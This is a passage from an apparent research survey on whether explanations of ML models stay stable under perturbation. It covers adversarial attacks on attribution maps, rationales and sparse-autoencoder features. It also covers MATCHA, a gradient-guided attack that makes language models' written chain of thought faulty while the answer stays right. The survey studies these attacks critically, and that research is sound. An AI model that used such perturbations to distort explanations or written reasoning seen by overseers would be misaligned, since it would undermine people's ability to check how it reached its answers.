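Ivankay, Girardi and colleagues (2022) brought explanation attacks to text in *Fooling Explanations in Text Classifiers*, with a method called TextExplanationFooler. It blanks out each word in turn and measures how much the attribution map changes, then works through the words from largest effect to smallest. For each word, it considers up to 15 near-synonyms with the same part of speech and picks the one that changes the map the most without changing the top label. It stops when it has replaced a set fraction of the words.

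This search needs the model's outputs and explanations but not its gradients or weights. ExplainFooler, from *Perturbing Inputs for Fragile Interpretations in Deep Natural Language Processing* (2021), works similarly and also rejects swaps that change the label.

Ivankay and colleagues used five datasets: news topics (AG's News), two sets of film reviews (MR and IMDB), fake news and Yelp ratings. They trained up to six kinds of model on each. The older designs were a convolutional network, an LSTM (which reads words in sequence) and an LSTM with attention. The others were the transformers BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet. They attacked explanations based on gradient maps, integrated gradients and attention weights.

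Stability here is the correlation between the word scores before and after the attack, where 1 means that the two sets of scores agree perfectly up to scale. In one news story, the correlation fell to −0.07 while the model's confidence in the topic "World" only dropped from 0.99 to 0.97. In a film review, replacing "excitement" with "arousal" and "power" with "wattage" lowered the correlation to 0.18.

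Ivankay and colleagues plotted the correlation against the fraction of words replaced, from 0 to 0.4, and summarised each result as the area under the curve. A perfectly stable map would score about 0.4. For the attention weights of an LSTM on AG's News, they report an area of 0.0 under attack and 0.17 with random synonyms. For integrated gradients on MR, the areas were 0.01 and 0.14. The attack reduced the area more than random synonyms did for every dataset, model and explanation method they tried, but random synonyms clearly reduced it too.

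The attack's strength came mostly from how it chose synonyms. Replacing words in a random order made it only slightly weaker, but picking synonyms at random made it little better than a fully random attack. No architecture was clearly more robust when the explanation was a gradient map or integrated gradients. Transformers' attention weights were more robust than the LSTM's, although BERT's were less stable in later layers than in earlier ones.

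The attack can change a text's meaning while keeping its label. In the news story above, it changed "romanians pitch rumsfeld on base location" to "romanians pitch clinton on base places". The topic is still world news, but the story is now about a different politician. Ivankay and colleagues measured similarity of meaning with a separate language model, and the scores mostly stayed above 0.7. Scores in that range evidently allow some substantial changes in meaning, and we should expect a good explanation to change with some of them.

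They also tested transfer by taking sentences altered to fool one model and explanation method and measuring how much the map changed for another. Transferred perturbations lowered the correlation more than random swaps did, in some cases by roughly 0.4 more with about 10% of the words replaced. But they were much less effective than attacks aimed directly at the second model.

Some of these weaknesses are therefore common to several models. But a rare or awkward synonym could disturb many models for different reasons, so a shared weakness doesn't mean the models share their reasoning. The search also keeps the label fixed only for the first model, so the second model's map may have changed along with its prediction.

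A cruder attack needs no access to any model when it is used. Ivankay and colleagues ran TextExplanationFooler on half of their test data and listed the most common replacement for each word. Making these replacements in the other half lowered the correlation more than random swaps did. The replacements included "tar" for "oil", "whopping" for "great" and "goldman" for "reuters", so they also changed the meaning of some texts.

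### Changing the words a model selects

UAT2E, Zhang and colleagues' attack on word-selecting classifiers, inserts the same five groups of five tokens (words or pieces of words) into every text in a dataset. It then repeatedly replaces each inserted token with one of 15 candidates, using gradients to find the candidates most likely to help the attack.

UAT2E has two modes. One tries to stop the model from selecting the words it originally chose, and the other tries to make it select only the inserted tokens.

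The 200 tests covered five models, five datasets, two text encoders, two ways of training and both modes. The selections often moved to punctuation or other meaningless tokens. In one test on beer reviews, this happened in 57.0% of the affected samples, although the predicted sentiment stayed the same. A classifier can make the same prediction from commas, possibly because the rationalizer has read the whole review and its choice of commas carries information.

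Neither training on rationales marked by people nor adversarial training designed to protect the prediction prevented the attack. Models built on BERT were generally more affected than models with an older encoder. The inserted words were only slightly less effective against other models, although those models selected the inserted words less often.

A new selection changes the evidence that reaches the predictor, whereas a new attribution map might only reflect the method that produced it. However, adding 25 tokens to a text of at most 256 is a large change that any reader would notice.

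### Walking along inputs with equal output

The searches described so far look for a changed explanation, then check that the prediction is unchanged or penalise changes to it. *Unveiling Transformer Perception by Exploring Input Manifolds* (Benfenati, Ferrara and colleagues, 2025) instead starts from the prediction, with a method for moving through the inputs that give a model the same class probabilities.

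The method uses the Jacobian J, a table of how fast each output changes with each input. A small input step v changes the outputs by about Jv. The squared size of that change is about vᵀGv, where G = JᵀJ is the pulled-back output metric.

To see how this works, take a model with the single output f(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂ at the point (2, 1), where the output is 2. The derivative with respect to x₁ is x₂, and vice versa, so:

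> J = (1, 2)
>
> G = JᵀJ = [[1, 2], [2, 4]]

An eigenvector of G is a direction v that G only stretches or shrinks, so that Gv = λv for some number λ, its eigenvalue. G has two:

> G(1, 2) = (5, 10) = 5 · (1, 2)
>
> G(2, −1) = (0, 0) = 0 · (2, −1)

The direction (2, −1) has an eigenvalue of zero. Doubling a small change in x₁ and pairing it with an opposite change in x₂ leaves the product almost the same. With a step of length proportional to t, the exact outputs are:

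> f(2 + 2t, 1 − t) = 2 − 2t²
>
> f(2 + t, 1 + 2t) = 2 + 5t + 2t²

At t = 0.1, the zero direction gives 1.98 and the other gives 2.52. At t = 0.01, the zero direction gives 1.9998, so the error shrinks much faster than the step.

The same reasoning applies to any number of inputs and outputs. Since vᵀGv = ‖Jv‖², an eigenvector v of G with eigenvalue zero has Jv = 0, so moving along it changes no output to first order. To keep the output fixed over a longer distance, we take small steps and recompute the direction each time. In the example, this traces the curve x₁x₂ = 2. At the point (1, 2) on that curve, the output is still 2, but the gradient has turned from (1, 2) to (2, 1) because the curve bends, as in the curvature argument. The input with twice as much credit is now x₁ instead of x₂.

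*A singular Riemannian geometry approach to Deep Neural Networks I. Theoretical foundations* (Benfenati and Marta, 2022) develops the general theory, in which distinct inputs can be at distance zero from each other and so belong to the same equivalence class. *A singular Riemannian geometry approach to Deep Neural Networks II* (2021) works through small examples in which these classes are curves.

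Large models have many such directions. Suppose a classifier takes 784 pixels and returns ten probabilities. The probabilities must add up to one, so at most nine can vary independently, and at least 775 independent directions leave all ten unchanged to first order. This count alone guarantees that some different inputs give equal outputs, so we learn about a model from which inputs those are.

Benfenati and colleagues turned the theory into an algorithm called SiMEC. At each step, it computes G, picks a zero-eigenvalue direction at random and moves a short distance along it. A companion algorithm, SiMExp, follows the other directions to change the probabilities. Finding the eigenvectors takes time proportional to the cube of the number of input dimensions, which makes both algorithms slow for large inputs. Users can reduce this time by changing only selected words or image patches.

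For text, SiMEC moves through the space of embeddings, the vectors that stand for words inside the model. Most points it reaches don't correspond to actual words, so Benfenati and colleagues use a language model to convert them back into text, which they acknowledge adds noise. The guarantee of equal probabilities applies to the path through the embeddings, so we would have to run the converted sentence through the original model to check that it gets the same output.

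SiMEC also doesn't search for a changed rationale. It finds inputs with equal outputs, so researchers still have to compare the model's reasons at those inputs. After many steps, it can move far enough from the starting input that the meaning changes. The equal output is then an example of excessive invariance.

### What each search holds fixed

The searches differ in what they hold fixed, which affects how their results can be interpreted. If a perturbation preserves only the top label, a change in the map might reflect a change in the model's confidence. That is less likely if the perturbation preserves all the probabilities.

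| Search | What changes | What stays fixed | How |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ghorbani and colleagues | Attribution map | Top label | Keeps only images with the original label |
| Dombrowski and colleagues | Attribution map, towards a target | All class probabilities, approximately | Penalty in the loss |
| Pesce and colleagues | Attribution map | Top label, but not enforced | Faint blending |
| Ivankay and colleagues | Attribution map | Top label | Rejects swaps that change it |
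| Zhang and colleagues | Selected words | Top label | Penalty, then exclusion of texts that flip |
| Benfenati and colleagues | The input, with no target rationale | All class probabilities, approximately | Steps along zero-eigenvalue directions |

None of these holds the representation fixed. X-Shift comes closer, since it penalises changes to CLIP's whole-image vector, and researchers create model metamers by matching the representation directly. MATCHA, an attack on language models' written reasoning, holds only the final answer fixed.

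### Proving that an explanation can't move far

Failing to find a perturbation that changes an explanation doesn't prove that the explanation is stable, because a better search might find one. In *Robust Explanation Constraints for Neural Networks*, Wicker, Heo and colleagues (2022) instead computed a limit on how much any perturbation of a given size can change an explanation.

One method starts with a box containing every input within ε of the original. It works out the lowest and highest value each unit could take for inputs in the box, layer by layer, then does the same for the gradient as it passes back through the network. This gives a range for each entry of the gradient map. If no map within those ranges would count as a successful attack, the box contains no successful attack.

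We can do this by hand for Model A at (0.8, 0.7). If each input can change by up to 0.04, x₁ − x₂ must lie between 0.02 and 0.18, so x₁ is always the larger input and the gradient is (1, 0) throughout the box. If each input can change by up to 0.06, x₁ − x₂ lies between −0.02 and 0.22. Either input could then be the larger, so each entry of the gradient could be anywhere from 0 to 1. The gradient does flip at (0.74, 0.76), which is inside this larger box.

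These ranges contain every possible value but are wider than necessary. In the second case, they include a map of (0, 0), which Model A never produces. The method may therefore fail to certify a network whose explanations are stable. But the calculation is fast and takes about as much computation as four ordinary passes through the network.

The bound covers every input in the box, whatever label the model predicts, so it includes the label-preserving ones. That makes it stricter than our question requires, since it also counts changes in the map that come with a new prediction.

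Wicker and colleagues also used the width of the ranges as a penalty during training, which pushes the network to behave like a linear model around each training example. This was the only training method they compared that produced certified explanations on all six of their datasets, which covered finance, handwritten digits and medical images. For one small network trained on MNIST digits, they proved that no possible image would produce a map that met their threshold for being focused on a corner.

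Training for this stability reduced accuracy. On MNIST, accuracy fell by about 2% for every 0.01 increase in the ε used in training. It fell by 5% on images of skin conditions and 3% on chest X-rays. An ordinary network trained on the X-rays resisted the explanation attacks that were tried, but it could not be certified. Its explanations may be stable, or the attacks may have missed a perturbation that would change them.

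## Does a changed explanation mean the model reasoned differently?

When an explanation attack succeeds, the explanation changes but the prediction stays the same. This could mean either that the explanation method is unreliable and the model reasoned as before, or that the model reasoned differently and the explanation reflected the change.

Researchers often assume, without testing, either that the model's reasoning changed or that only the explanation did. Sakib and colleagues found that a classifier's SHAP values were very inconsistent across paraphrased positive texts and took this as a sign of "unreliable reasoning". The X-Shift paper moved CLIP's heatmaps and concluded that the model's decision process had barely changed. Both assumptions could also be partly right, since an explanation can exaggerate a small real change in reasoning.

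### Changing the explanation but not the computation

An explanation can change even when the input and the model stay the same. Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026) point out in *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* that most attribution methods involve some randomness, so their scores can vary between runs. For example, LIME fits a simple model to the classifier's answers on randomly altered copies of the input, and a new set of copies can produce a different explanation.

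Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, devised a test that doesn't depend on randomness. They trained a network on MNIST digits with pixel values from 0 to 1. They then subtracted 1 from every pixel and made a second network that cancels this shift. The only difference between the networks is in the biases, the constants that the first-layer units add to their weighted sums:

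> Network 1: z = w·x + b
>
> Network 2: z = w·(x + m) + (b − w·m) = w·x + b

Here m is the shift. Every first-layer unit computes the same z in both networks, so all later activations and the output are the same too. Any difference between the two networks' attribution maps must come from the attribution method.

Plain gradient maps were identical, but the maps changed for gradient × input, which multiplies each entry of the gradient by the pixel's value. Integrated gradients maps also changed when the reference was an image of all zeros. They stayed the same when the reference was the darkest image in the data, because that image shifts along with the input. This only worked because every pixel moved by the same amount. When Kindermans and colleagues shifted the pixels by a checkered pattern, the integrated gradients maps changed with both references.

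We can run the same test on Model A, whose score is the larger of its two inputs, by subtracting 1 from both inputs and having the model add it back. The input (0.8, 0.7) becomes (−0.2, −0.3), and the score is still 0.8. The gradient is still (1, 0), but gradient × input changes from (0.8, 0) to (−0.2, 0). The SHAP values, with absent inputs set to zero, change from (0.45, 0.35) to (−0.1, −0.1).

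These methods fail because they treat zero as a neutral value. In MNIST, zero means black in the original encoding and white in the shifted one, so a map with a zero reference compares the digit with a black image in the first case and a white image in the second. Both maps are arguably correct for their own reference image, but a user can't tell from the heatmap which image was used.

Kindermans and colleagues could even choose what the map would show. They calculated a shift that would make the gradient × input map show a cat, and limited it to 0.3 per pixel so that the digit stayed visible. The digit's maps from gradient × input and integrated gradients then showed a cat. PatternAttribution, which estimates its reference from the data, gave the same map as before.

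An attribution map can change while the model's reasoning stays exactly the same. But Kindermans and colleagues changed the network as well as the input, whereas an ordinary explanation attack changes only the input. Their test also left plain gradient maps unchanged, so it doesn't explain the attacks on those maps. Those attacks exploit the curvature of a fixed network, and they do alter its activations.

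### Concepts read from a language model's activations

Methods that look inside a model can be unstable too. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network trained to rewrite a language model's activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Ideally, each feature stands for one recognisable concept. Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability Illusions with Sparse Autoencoders*, tested how much these features change when the text changes slightly.

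Researchers used language models from the Gemma 2 and Llama 3 families, with dictionaries of up to 131,000 features. After they changed a single token, only about 20% to 30% of the most active features stayed among the most active. They could also switch off about 90% of the individual features they targeted.

Those changes came from a deliberate search, but ordinary edits also had an effect. Li and colleagues made 50 versions of each text, each with one word replaced by a synonym. On average, 66% to 73% of the most active features stayed the same, depending on the model and dictionary. None of the swaps switched off the individual features the researchers were tracking.

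An SAE computes its features from the model's activations, so if the attacks changed the features, they must also have changed the activations. What matters is how much. Li and colleagues trained probes to detect one broad concept in each dataset, such as whether a news headline was about business. After the attacks, the share of texts in which a probe missed its concept rose by 0 to 4.5 percentage points. They take this to suggest that the attacks "do not substantially alter the base model's internal representations".

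That seems too strong. A headline's representation can change a lot and still be recognisably about business, and the probes don't measure how far the activations moved overall. When they compare layers, Li and colleagues suggest that small changes to a text can cause disproportionate changes in activations. They also didn't hold the model's output strictly fixed. They compared the model's summaries from before and after the change, which sometimes differed but rarely mentioned the new token.

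Still, there are good reasons to think an SAE can exaggerate a small change. Many SAEs keep only the k strongest features and set the rest to zero. If k is 2 and three features have strengths of 0.50, 0.41 and 0.40, raising the third by 0.02 sets the second to zero. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (2026) found that features in these SAEs do drop out when a text is reworded, and that a feature's closeness to the cutoff predicts whether it will. Features can also interfere with one another. In simulations, *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) showed that adding some features to the activations can stop an SAE from detecting another feature, even though nothing has suppressed it.

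The features a sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns depend partly on its random seed. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) cites a finding by Paulo and Belrose that about 70% of features differ between SAEs trained on the same model and data with different seeds. A change in one SAE's features may therefore be hard to find in another's.

### Why the reasoning might really have changed

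Ju and colleagues argue that researchers are too quick to blame the explanation method when an explanation changes. Adversarial examples show that a network can process two inputs very differently even when people can't tell them apart, and requiring the same label does little to prevent this. If the computation did change, a faithful explanation should change too, and the usual stability test would wrongly count that as a failure.

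Their first experiment shows how oddly a model can reach an answer. They trained a BERT model on RACE, a set of multiple-choice reading questions, and it got 65.7% right. When they deleted the questions, leaving only the passages and answer options, the model kept its original answer 64.0% of the time, usually with little loss of confidence. An attribution map that assigned no importance to the question might therefore be accurate, even though it would look absurd to a person.

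Ju and colleagues used the word-selecting classifier described earlier to test whether the reasoning itself can change, because the attribution methods were in dispute. They measured the overlap between selections with the F1 score, which is 1 for identical selections and 0 for selections with no words in common. The classifier selected about 20% of the words in film-review sentences. The average overlap was 0.32 after a search that changed 10% of the words and kept the prediction, and 0.18 when 20% were changed. On MNLI, where the model judges whether one sentence follows from another, the selections were larger and the overlap was higher, at 0.37 to 0.52.

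This is the best evidence that an explanation attack can change what a model bases its answer on, because the final classifier receives only the selected words. But this evidence depends on whether the selected words show how the model reaches its answer.

*The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models* (Zheng, Booth and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which the words a model selects don't explain its prediction. Suppose the selector works out the sentiment from the whole sentence, then passes the classifier only the first word if the sentiment is positive and the first two if it is negative. The classifier could predict the sentiment by counting the words, and it would be as accurate as the selector's hidden judgement, but the selected words would explain nothing. In a less obvious version, the selector decides the sentiment first and then passes on the three most positive or three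 most negative words to match, so its selections would look entirely reasonable.

In this example, two positive sentences with different first words have no selected words in common, even if the selector judged them the same way. Ju and colleagues say the reasoning can't be similar if the selected words don't overlap. That follows for the final classifier, but not for a model whose selector has already made the decision.

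Zheng and colleagues show that the selections are hard to understand, but not that trained models use such a code. They trained two models on film reviews with five levels of sentiment, then replaced one noun, verb or adjective at a time with a natural-sounding synonym. People who checked 100 of these changes found that 91 kept the sentiment, and that in all 91 the same selected words would still support the prediction.

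Among the word replacements that preserved the model's prediction, 33.5% changed the selection in one model and 22.6% in the other. Most of these changes added or removed a single word. In the less stable model, though, over 70% of them occurred somewhere other than the replaced word, often five or more words away. In that model, any word with a weight above zero counted as selected, so some of the changes may have been trivial.

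Graduate students who knew machine learning then tried to match selections to the original and altered sentences. They got 45 of 80 pairs right, about as many as they would get by guessing.

Ju and colleagues suggest testing explanation methods on models that resist adversarial examples, and excluding low-confidence predictions. Both steps should make a real change in reasoning less likely, so a changed explanation is stronger evidence against the method. A real change is still possible, because a model's gradients can change direction even when its predictions are robust.

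### Measuring stability only where the prediction held

In *Feature Attribution Stability Suite*, Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar (2026) built a benchmark that discards every pair of images for which a network's predictions differ. They rotated images by 15 degrees, moved them sideways, brightened them, added noise or compressed them as JPEGs. They used about 70,000 images, four networks and four explanation methods, including GradientSHAP, which approximates SHAP values using gradients, and Grad-CAM, which makes a coarse heatmap from a late layer of the network.

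For each pair that kept its prediction, the similarity score was the average of three measures: how similar the maps' spatial structure was, how well their pixel rankings agreed, and how much their top 100 values overlapped. Identical maps score 1.

| Method | ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | MS-COCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.722 | 0.717 | 0.671 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.457 | 0.540 | 0.444 |
| GradientSHAP | 0.429 | 0.494 | 0.426 |
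| LIME | 0.332 | 0.368 | 0.320 |

For integrated gradients on ImageNet, the ranking measure was 0.603, which is worse than it looks. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar rescaled this measure to make unrelated rankings score 0.5, so the actual correlation was only about 0.21. The overlap measure was 0.06, which means about 11 of the top 100 values stayed in the top 100.

All four methods explained the same networks on the same images, so the differences between the methods can't come from the networks' reasoning. The gap in stability between Grad-CAM and integrated gradients was about twice the largest difference between networks for any one method. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar conclude that stability depends mainly on the explanation method.

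That doesn't make Grad-CAM the most faithful method, because its maps start as a 7 × 7 grid, which blurs small changes whether or not they are real. An online catalogue from DFKI, a German AI research centre, describes a test for explanations that are stable but uninformative, in which researchers randomise the network's weights. If the explanation stays the same, it probably revealed little about the network.

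The benchmark also has some problems. It compares maps pixel by pixel, so a map that correctly rotated with the object would lose points. Its filter requires only that the top class stay the same, so the model's confidence may have changed a lot.

The filter also removed most of the data. On average, 30.9% of rotated images and 34.5% of noisy ones kept their prediction, compared with 1% or less for the other three changes. The supplement to *Feature Attribution Stability Suite* puts those three below 0.1% on ImageNet. That would be fewer than 40 of the 40,000 images, but the main paper reports at least 553 pairs for every condition. The main paper also gives Grad-CAM an overall average of 0.722 on ImageNet, which is below its averages for the individual networks (0.790 to 0.829). Grad-CAM leads for every network and dataset, so its ranking is safer to rely on than the exact scores.

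### Comparing the activations

One way to find out whether the model changed is to look at its activations. Stability scores often divide the change in the explanation by the change in the input. Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations*, object that this assumes the model behaves the same way on similar inputs. They argue that an explanation should change where the model's behaviour does, and propose dividing by the change in the model's representation instead:

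> instability = largest value of (relative change in explanation) / (relative change in representation)

The search covers nearby inputs with the same predicted class. A high value means that the explanation changed much more than the activations did, which suggests a problem with the explanation method. If the explanation changed a lot but the value is low, the activations also changed a lot, and the model may have reasoned differently.

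Agarwal and colleagues show that the second case can happen. They trained a small network to separate two classes of points, then slightly altered some of them. All the altered points kept their predicted class, but some had representations far from the original and close to those of the other class.

The result can depend on how we measure the change. A network can compute Model A's score, x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), using a hidden unit for ReLU(x₁ − x₂). When the input changes from (0.751, 0.750) to (0.750, 0.751), this unit's output falls from 0.001 to 0. The absolute change is only 0.001, but the relative change, which Agarwal and colleagues use, is 100%.

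We also can't tell from the distance between activations whether a change matters. Activations can move a long way in a direction that later layers don't use, or a short way in one that affects the answer.

### Removing the features that are said to matter

A more direct check is to intervene on the inputs. *Do RUL explanations hold up?* (2026) tests explanations of models that predict how much longer an engine will last. It zeroes the inputs that an explanation credits most, up to 40% of them, and checks how quickly the prediction changes. If the explanation is faithful, the prediction should change quickly.

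We can compare two inputs by removing the same features from both. Suppose an attack shifts the explanation's credit from one word to another. If the model's reasoning changed in the same way, removing the first word should affect the prediction more in the original sentence, and removing the second should affect it more in the altered one. If each removal has the same effect in both sentences, the explanation probably changed while the model's reasoning stayed the same.

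For Model A at (0.8, 0.7), setting x₁ to zero lowers the score by 0.1, and setting x₂ to zero has no effect on it. At (0.74, 0.76), setting x₁ to zero has no effect, and setting x₂ to zero lowers the score by 0.02. This agrees with the gradient map, where all the credit moved from x₁ to x₂. But the answer stays "yes" in all four cases because either input alone is enough. The intervention therefore confirms that a different input sets the score, but doesn't show that the answer depends on a different one.

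Ju and colleagues warn that removing features is itself an attribution method, so testing an explanation this way may only show that two methods resemble each other. They compared three methods on a sentiment classifier. Leave-one-out deletes each word in turn, Marg averages over likely replacements for a word, and HEDGE hides the other words behind blank padding. The table gives the average drop in the model's confidence when they altered the text according to each method's scores. A larger drop is supposed to mean a more faithful explanation.

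| How the test altered the text | Leave-one-out | Marg | HEDGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted important words | **0.541** | 0.477 | 0.466 |
| Replaced important words with likely ones | 0.378 | **0.391** | 0.324 |
| Padded over unimportant words | 0.935 | 0.928 | **0.978** |

Each method scored best on the test that most resembled its own procedure. Deleting or hiding words also produces strange texts, and Zheng and colleagues note that a model's predictions on these may be arbitrary. It therefore makes sense to try several kinds of removal and trust only differences that appear in all of them. Researchers can also intervene on components inside the network, as they do when tracing circuits.

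### Trying several explanation methods

An attack usually targets one explanation method, so other methods can help check the result. If only the targeted method's explanation changes, the change more likely comes from the method than from the model's reasoning. It is harder to attribute the change to any one method when methods that work in quite different ways all show it.

Elangovan and Ting (2026) show how misleading a single method can be in *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*. They trained three networks to classify chest X-rays, then measured how much the regions highlighted in each network's heatmaps overlapped between an earlier and a later stage of training. They used only the 2,430 images that all three networks classified correctly at both stages.

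| Network | LayerCAM overlap | Grad-CAM++ overlap |
|---|---|---|
| InceptionV3 | 0.777 | 0.643 |
| DenseNet201 | 0.699 | 0.690 |
| ResNet50V2 | 0.519 | 0.383 |

InceptionV3 looks the most stable with LayerCAM, but DenseNet201 looks the most stable with Grad-CAM++. Elangovan and Ting argue that researchers shouldn't generalize about a model's stability from one explanation method.

In this experiment the networks' weights changed between the two stages, so some of the change in the heatmaps may well reflect a real change in reasoning. The two methods give different estimates of how much, and we can't tell from the difference which is right. Matching estimates would also have been limited evidence, because both methods build their heatmaps from gradients at the same layer and could be wrong in the same way.

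## Can a language model's written reasoning fail while its answer stays right?

Researchers produce an attribution map by applying a method to a model, so a change in the map may come from the method. The model writes its chain of thought itself, but the text may have had little to do with how the model reached its answer. Jiang and colleagues call this possibility the Decoupling Hypothesis and designed an attack, MATCHA, to look for it. MATCHA makes small changes to a question and searches for a version that the model still answers correctly but with faulty reasoning.

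### How MATCHA works

MATCHA has the model state its answer before its reasoning. If there are three cars in a car park and two more arrive, the model first writes that the answer is 5 and only then works through the sum. MATCHA skips any question that the model gets wrong at this stage. For the rest, it looks for a perturbed question that makes this quantity as large as possible:

> L = L_c − λL_a

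L_c is the cross-entropy between the model's original and new predictions for the reasoning tokens, so it grows as the reasoning diverges. L_a is the same measure for the text up to the answer, and subtracting it penalises changes to the answer. The weight λ adjusts for the lengths of the two passages and is meant to make every token count equally.

The main version of the attack changes the text by inserting random tokens at random places, which lengthens the question by about a fifth. It then uses gradients to find the inserted tokens with the most influence on L and to choose replacements for them. Before the attack accepts a replacement, a second language model checks whether the question still means the same thing. After each round, the target model answers the new question, and GPT-3.5-turbo judges the new reasoning against the original. The attack runs for up to five rounds, stopping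 early if the answer becomes wrong or the judge rejects the reasoning.

The other version leaves the words unchanged and shifts their embedding vectors. Like FGSM, it follows the sign of the gradient, and it caps the total shift at 0.5% to 3%, depending on the dataset. The shifted vectors still correspond to the same words, so nobody could produce this perturbation by typing a question.

### How often it succeeded

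The success rate is the share of attacked questions for which the answer is still right but the judge finds the reasoning wrong. The "unattackable" rate is the share for which both are still right. For the rest, the attack made the answer wrong.

Jiang and colleagues tested five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on one-step arithmetic problems (SingleEq), multi-step school mathematics (GSM8K) and commonsense questions (StrategyQA). The table shows averages across the three datasets. Each "answer wrong" figure is 100% minus the other two rates.

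| Model | Tokens: success | Tokens: unattackable | Tokens: answer wrong | Embeddings: success | Embeddings: answer wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 13.7% | 56.1% | 30.2% | 15.2% | 55.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 11.9% | 46.0% | 42.1% | 7.1% | 15.7% |
| Zephyr-7B | 11.3% | 38.6% | 50.1% | 5.8% | 26.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 11.1% | 42.2% | 46.7% | 15.2% | 54.8% |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | 3.7% | 54.1% | 42.2% | 8.8% | 68.9% |

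For every model, both versions of MATCHA made the answer wrong more often than they left a right answer with faulty reasoning. At the extreme, the embedding attack on Qwen made about 98% of its SingleEq answers wrong and left a right answer with faulty reasoning on 0.5%. MATCHA is designed to search for label-preserving perturbations, but most of the changes it causes are ordinary adversarial examples.

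Much of MATCHA's success also comes from the random tokens. On GSM8K with Llama-3-8B, inserting random tokens alone succeeded 10.0% of the time, compared with 14.7% for the full method. The gap looks larger among questions whose answer stayed right, where the judge rejected the reasoning for about 17% after random insertion and 27% after MATCHA. But these percentages are based on few questions, because Llama-3-8B originally answered only about 212 of the 1,319 GSM8K questions correctly. The full method succeeded on about 31 of those, and random insertion on about 21.

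The gradient search doesn't seem to add much beyond that. Tripling the rounds from 5 to 15 left the success rate about the same. Removing L_a, the term meant to protect the answer, lowered the success rate slightly, to 13.0%, but didn't increase the share of wrong answers (45.5%, compared with 46.3% for the full method). Inserting twice as many tokens cut the success rate from 15.2% to 1.5%, which is odd if the attack works by disrupting fragile reasoning.

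Across the five models, the token attack succeeded on an average of about 6% of SingleEq questions, 12% of GSM8K questions and 14% of StrategyQA questions. Jiang and colleagues conclude that multi-step and commonsense reasoning are more fragile. That may be right, but StrategyQA questions have yes-or-no answers, so a model whose reasoning strays from the question can still answer correctly half the time by chance.

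### What counts as faulty reasoning

The success rate depends on the judge, GPT-3.5-turbo. Jiang and colleagues checked 50 examples from each dataset by hand and agreed with it about 80% of the time. For Llama-3-8B, the judge rejected the reasoning in about a fifth of the cases where the answer stayed right. If most of the judge's mistakes were rejections of sound reasoning, they could account for much of that fifth, but if it mostly missed real errors, the true share would be higher.

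A reference can also sway a model judging reasoning. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) gave seven language models sound solutions to physics problems along with a wrong answer labelled as correct. The models reported errors in these solutions 58 percentage points more often than when they had the true answer. In most of the new false alarms, they blamed a step in the middle of the argument. MATCHA's judge also works from a reference, the model's original reasoning, so it might reject sound reasoning that takes a different route, or accept an error that was already in the original.

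Such errors may be common. *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (2026) scored reasoning from Mistral-7B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B without any attack, and found flaws in the reasoning behind 50% to 69% of their correct answers. Its scoring method differs from MATCHA's, so the figures aren't directly comparable. But they show why an attack needs a baseline, because a faulty chain of thought after a perturbation is informative only if the original was sound.

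In the examples that Jiang and colleagues print as successes, the model gives the right answer but its written reasoning goes wrong. In one problem, Mr. Guzman packs 48 doughnuts into 4 boxes. An inserted token separates the 4 from the 8, and Mistral-7B answers 12 but then reasons about 4 boxes of 4 doughnuts. In another, Tom has 9 balloons and Sara has 8. DeepSeek-R1-7B answers 17, then misreads the garbled 9 as 19 and calculates a total of 27. People who checked 50 altered questions from each dataset thought that 88% to 98% had kept their meaning, but a token inside or next to a number can clearly make the number hard to read.

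In one example printed as a success, Llama-3-8B gives the wrong answer. A dog's owner gives away 7 puppies and has 5 left. The model's written reasoning repeatedly reaches the correct total of 12, but its final answer is 15.

### Transfer to GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o

Jiang and colleagues also tested the successful token perturbations on two closed models, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o. They call the transfer rates "non-trivial" and show them only in a chart. Perturbations found on Zephyr and Mistral transferred well to GPT-3.5-turbo, while those found on Qwen transferred best to GPT-4o, particularly for mathematics. StrategyQA perturbations often transferred to GPT-3.5-turbo but much less often to GPT-4o.

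The result for Qwen is based on very few questions, since its accuracy and success rates imply only about 9 successful perturbations on SingleEq and 13 on GSM8K. In half of this experiment, GPT-3.5-turbo was judging its own reasoning. A broken number, like an awkward synonym, could also confuse two models that reason quite differently.

### Why the answer comes first

Language models usually write their reasoning before their answer. In that order, a perturbation that spoils the reasoning tends to spoil the answer too, which makes it hard to study the two separately, so Jiang and colleagues had the models answer first. They compare this setup to a student who guesses the right answer and then invents a derivation. They also argue that people often use language models this way, to explain decisions already made.

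This is a reasonable way to test whether a model's explanations are stable. But it can't show that written reasoning is usually disconnected from the answer, because the design disconnects them by putting the answer first. Each token a language model writes can depend only on the text before it, so reasoning that follows the answer can't have produced it.

The order of the answer and the written steps matters in the balloon problem. The model answered first, and the steps it then wrote lead to 27. If it had written the steps first, it would probably have answered 27. The perturbation would then be an adversarial example, and the model's answer would follow from its reasoning.

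Answering first also limits which questions the attack can use. The five models got only 10% to 25% of GSM8K questions right this way. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (Jia and Mu, 2026) reports that Gemma-2-9B, a slightly larger model, got 86.5% right when it reasoned first. MATCHA therefore tests the minority of problems that these models can solve without writing out their reasoning, where written reasoning matters least.

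Knowing the answer can distort reasoning even without an attack. *Many Paths to the Same Mistake* (2026) asked models to write reasoning that led to a given wrong answer. The models often solved the problem correctly and then added an unjustified step to reach the target. In one case, a model correctly reached 18 and then changed the calculation to get 36.

Still, a model can settle on an answer early even when it writes its reasoning first. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) interrupted models at each step and made them answer immediately. On about half of the multiple-choice questions, the model's answer never changed from the one it gave with no reasoning. For those questions, the written steps may have done little more than explain a choice the model had already made.

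### Do the written steps produce the answer?

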